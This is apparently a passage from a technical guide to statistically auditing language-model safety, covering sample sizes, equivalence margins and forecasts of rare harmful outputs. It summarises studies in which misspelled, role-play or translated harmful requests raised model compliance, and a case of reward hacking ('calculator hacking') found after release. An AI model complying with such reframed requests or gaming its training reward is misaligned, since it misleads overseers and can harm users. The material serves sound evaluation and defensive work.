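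Passing a test on a model's most probable answers does not show how often the model will fail in a product that samples answers at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1 8B always used its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, at least one answer was harmful for 74% of the requests.

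### Responsiveness verification

*Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) applies the reversed test to models whose inputs change. Responsiveness is the probability that a permitted change to an input leads to a specified output. The tester defines the permitted changes, samples n of them, counts how often the output appears, and calculates the exact upper bound on responsiveness. If the bound is below a threshold τ, the tester concludes that responsiveness is below τ, which is a pass when the specified output is a violation.

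Their sample-size rule has two parts. With significance level α, even a spotless record needs

n > ln(α) / ln(1 − τ),

which at the 5% level means 29 samples for a threshold of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. To give a good model a reasonable chance of passing, the tester also chooses a margin δ and a power. The rule then uses the binomial distribution to find the sample size from which a model with a true rate of τ − δ always has at least that power. The word "always" is necessary because violations come in whole numbers, so adding a single sample can lower the power slightly.

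In one experiment, Cheon and colleagues tested whether four language models complied with fewer than 40% of harmful requests that the researchers had misspelled, framed as role play or translated. A pass means the test rejected the hypothesis that the model complies with 40% or more of such requests.

| Model | Original requests | Misspelled | Role play | Chinese | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
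| OLMo 2 7B | 22.7% | 54.4%, fail | 12.7%, pass | 54.4%, fail | 55.7%, fail |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 25.8%, pass | 27.1%, pass | 29.6%, pass | 29.6%, pass |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8% | 48.0%, fail | 36.1%, pass | 35.2%, pass | 41.8%, fail |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.4% | 62.5%, fail | 48.7%, fail | 61.4%, fail | 48.5%, fail |

OLMo looked safest on the original requests, but only Llama passed all four tests. The rule used each model's rate on the original requests to set the sample size for 95% power, which gave 79 samples for OLMo and 159 for Llama. OLMo's rate was much higher after most of the changes. Guessing the rate too low can keep a model from passing, but it does not make a wrong pass more likely.

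A ceiling of 40% is far looser than any rule of conduct would allow. The rates are also averages over many kinds of request, so Llama could comply with every request on a quarter of the topics and still pass.

### Requiring every slice to pass

An auditor can instead run the reversed test on each slice and pass the model only if every slice passes. Cheon and colleagues use the same rule when they are unsure which changes to allow. The rule needs no correction for multiple tests, because a model with a slice over the ceiling can pass only if that slice passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

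Setting a 2% ceiling on the violation rate in each of 1,000 topics takes 149 prompts per topic without a violation, or 149,000 in all, compared with 5,000 for the search for one strongly deviating topic. Many good models would also fail this test. A model with a true violation rate of 0.1% in every topic would show at least one violation in about 139 of the 1,000 topics by chance. Allowing up to four violations in 456 prompts per topic would give that model an 89% chance of passing, but would take 456,000 prompts.

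The result for each slice also depends on how its prompts are worded. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. For one request, rewording raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A model could therefore pass a test made of 149 copies of one question, yet violate its specification when a customer asks the same thing in other words.

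### Equivalence with a reference

If the standard is a reference model's rate rather than a maximum rate, the auditor can test whether the deployed model's rate differs from it by less than a margin ε. The usual method is two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis of one is that the deployed model's rate is at least ε higher than the reference model's, and that of the other is that it is at least ε lower. Rejecting both establishes that the rates differ by less than ε.

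For a rule of conduct, the auditor normally needs only the first of these tests, the non-inferiority test, because breaking the rule less often than the reference is not a fault. *AltRA-Test* (2026) covers tests of whether a language model can replace human annotators. In its simulations, models that were better than the humans passed 98.4% of the time under the standard rule and 3.0% under an equivalence rule. The equivalence rule also needed substantially more items.

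The result depends heavily on the margin. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of three points on a 100-point quality scale, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. That may suit translation scores, but for a flag rate of 1%, 0.2 standard deviations is two percentage points, so the rate could almost triple and stay within the margin. As with the tolerance in the behavioural shift audit, any margin above 0.069 percentage points would let the hearing-aid assistant pass with enough prompts. At a margin of 0.069 percentage points, the auditor would need about 257,000 prompts per model to give a conforming model an 80% chance of passing.

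An auditor can leave the choice of margin to readers by reporting the smallest margin within which the data would establish equivalence. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this, which prevents researchers from picking a convenient margin afterwards. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the smallest margin and also fixes one of five points in advance. With 635 test items, a system built on GPT-5.3-chat was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within five points, while the best system built on GPT-4.1 needed a margin of 12 points. Each system answered each item only once, without random sampling, so these margins do not account for variation between responses.

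### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The binomial bound treats all clean responses alike, although some prompts may have come much closer to a violation than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these differences to predict failures in a deployment far larger than the evaluation. For each query, they estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled response shows the behaviour. They calculate it from the model's word probabilities or estimate it by sampling many responses to the same query.

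The forecast has three steps.

1. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least as high.
3. Extend the line to rarer queries, such as the highest-scoring one in 100,000.

A straight line on this scale means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln p falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the worst query would have an elicitation probability of about 0.56% among 10,000 queries and 2.1% among 100,000.

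Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested this with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts for multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as seeking power, were much closer, with an average error of 0.06 orders of magnitude.

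The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the evaluation includes the kinds of query that will cause the worst failures. The second assumption can fail for the hearing-aid slice even when the first holds. An evaluation of 1,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of containing none about hearing aids. The ten highest scores then come from other topics, and the line extrapolates only from those. Yet a deployment of 100,000 prompts would contain about 100 hearing-aid prompts, on which the assistant breaks the rule every time. If the evaluation did include a hearing-aid prompt, sampling it repeatedly would expose the fault without a forecast.

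#### Tests since 2025

Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast with better estimates of the elicitation probabilities. They made a version of each model that misbehaves more readily, sampled from it, and weighted each response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than querying the original model, but it requires access to the model's weights. They then split 7,725 reworded harmful requests at random, and predictions from the 30% used for evaluation were reliable for the rest. But the requests were 25 versions each of 309 originals, so the 30% almost certainly included a version of every original, and the experiment did not test what happens when a whole kind of request is missing from the evaluation set.

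Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the original forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, with a response that begins with an offensive word as the behaviour. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. This does not prove that a kind of prompt was missing, because the forecast is also too low if the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. But the researchers do give a formula for a missing kind. If a kind of prompt has share s, the chance that it is absent from m evaluation prompts but present among N deployment prompts is

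(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

If a kind of prompt makes up 0.01% of inputs, there is a 90% chance that it will be absent from 1,000 evaluation prompts but appear among 100,000 deployment prompts. When this happens, using more of the high evaluation scores or fitting a different curve to them does not help, because none of the scores comes from that kind of prompt.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In a game where users try to extract a password, this reduced the squared error of the forecast about 60-fold. But the training data contained the rare kind of attack, so the method offers little protection against a slice of inputs that nobody has thought of.

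OpenAI's researchers avoid extrapolation by using far more data. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, take conversations that users had with an earlier model and let the new model write the next reply. A grader then measures how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. For GPT-5.4, the predictions were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, although they were better for most categories that changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating on the training reward, which occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations instead of the predicted 1.7. The researchers attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment, a source of error that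 binomial bounds do not account for.

### What a report of a pass must state

Suppose the provider fixes the hearing-aid fault. An auditor then tests the assistant for endorsements on 1,000 topics, using 150 prompts per topic, and finds no violation. A reader needs at least the following information to judge the result.

| Item | Entry in the invented report |
|---|---|
| Prompt distribution | English text conversations from last month's traffic, without business customers or attached files; prompts drawn at random within each topic and sent once, with customers' settings |
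| Slices covered | 1,000 listed topics, holding 97% of these prompts; no combinations of topics with personal details |
| Smallest detectable deviation | A violation rate of 2.8% in any one topic, which the audit had a 95% chance of detecting |
| Grader error | The grader caught 70 of 100 known violations; people checked every flag |
| Date | First and last day of sampling, with the exact model version |

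A violation rate has no meaning without a prompt distribution. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use a second model to generate artificial prompts and estimate how often these lead to extremely long or repetitive answers. The estimates vary substantially with the choice of second model, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. Excluding some kinds of traffic also changes what a rate describes. Williams and colleagues exclude business customers, programming tools and conversations with attached files, among others, and say that their estimates best represent the remaining traffic.

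The list of slices shows where the audit provides no evidence. In the invented report, the missing 3% of prompts could have any violation rate, and so could hearing-aid questions that mention a particular pension fund.

Each slice needs its own detectable deviation, even when one has been set for all traffic. Williams and colleagues set an overall threshold of about 0.003% of conversations. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 conversations without a sighting. A behaviour confined to a topic with 0.1% of traffic could affect almost 3% of the conversations on that topic without reaching the overall threshold.

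Violations that the grader misses raise the bound for each slice. With a perfect grader, 150 clean responses would bound a topic's violation rate at 2.0%. If the grader detects 70% of violations, the bound rises to 2.8%. That sensitivity is an estimate from 100 known violations, and at its lower limit of about 62% the bound would be 3.2%. If the grader misses more violations on some topics than on others, those topics need their own sensitivity estimates.

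The report should state the test date and model version to identify which model the evidence describes, since the provider can change the model the next day. It should also list every earlier audit of the same version, including those the model failed. A model exactly at the ceiling has a 5% chance of passing one reversed test, but if the provider commissions 20 independent tests of that model, it has a 64% chance of getting at least one pass it can publish.
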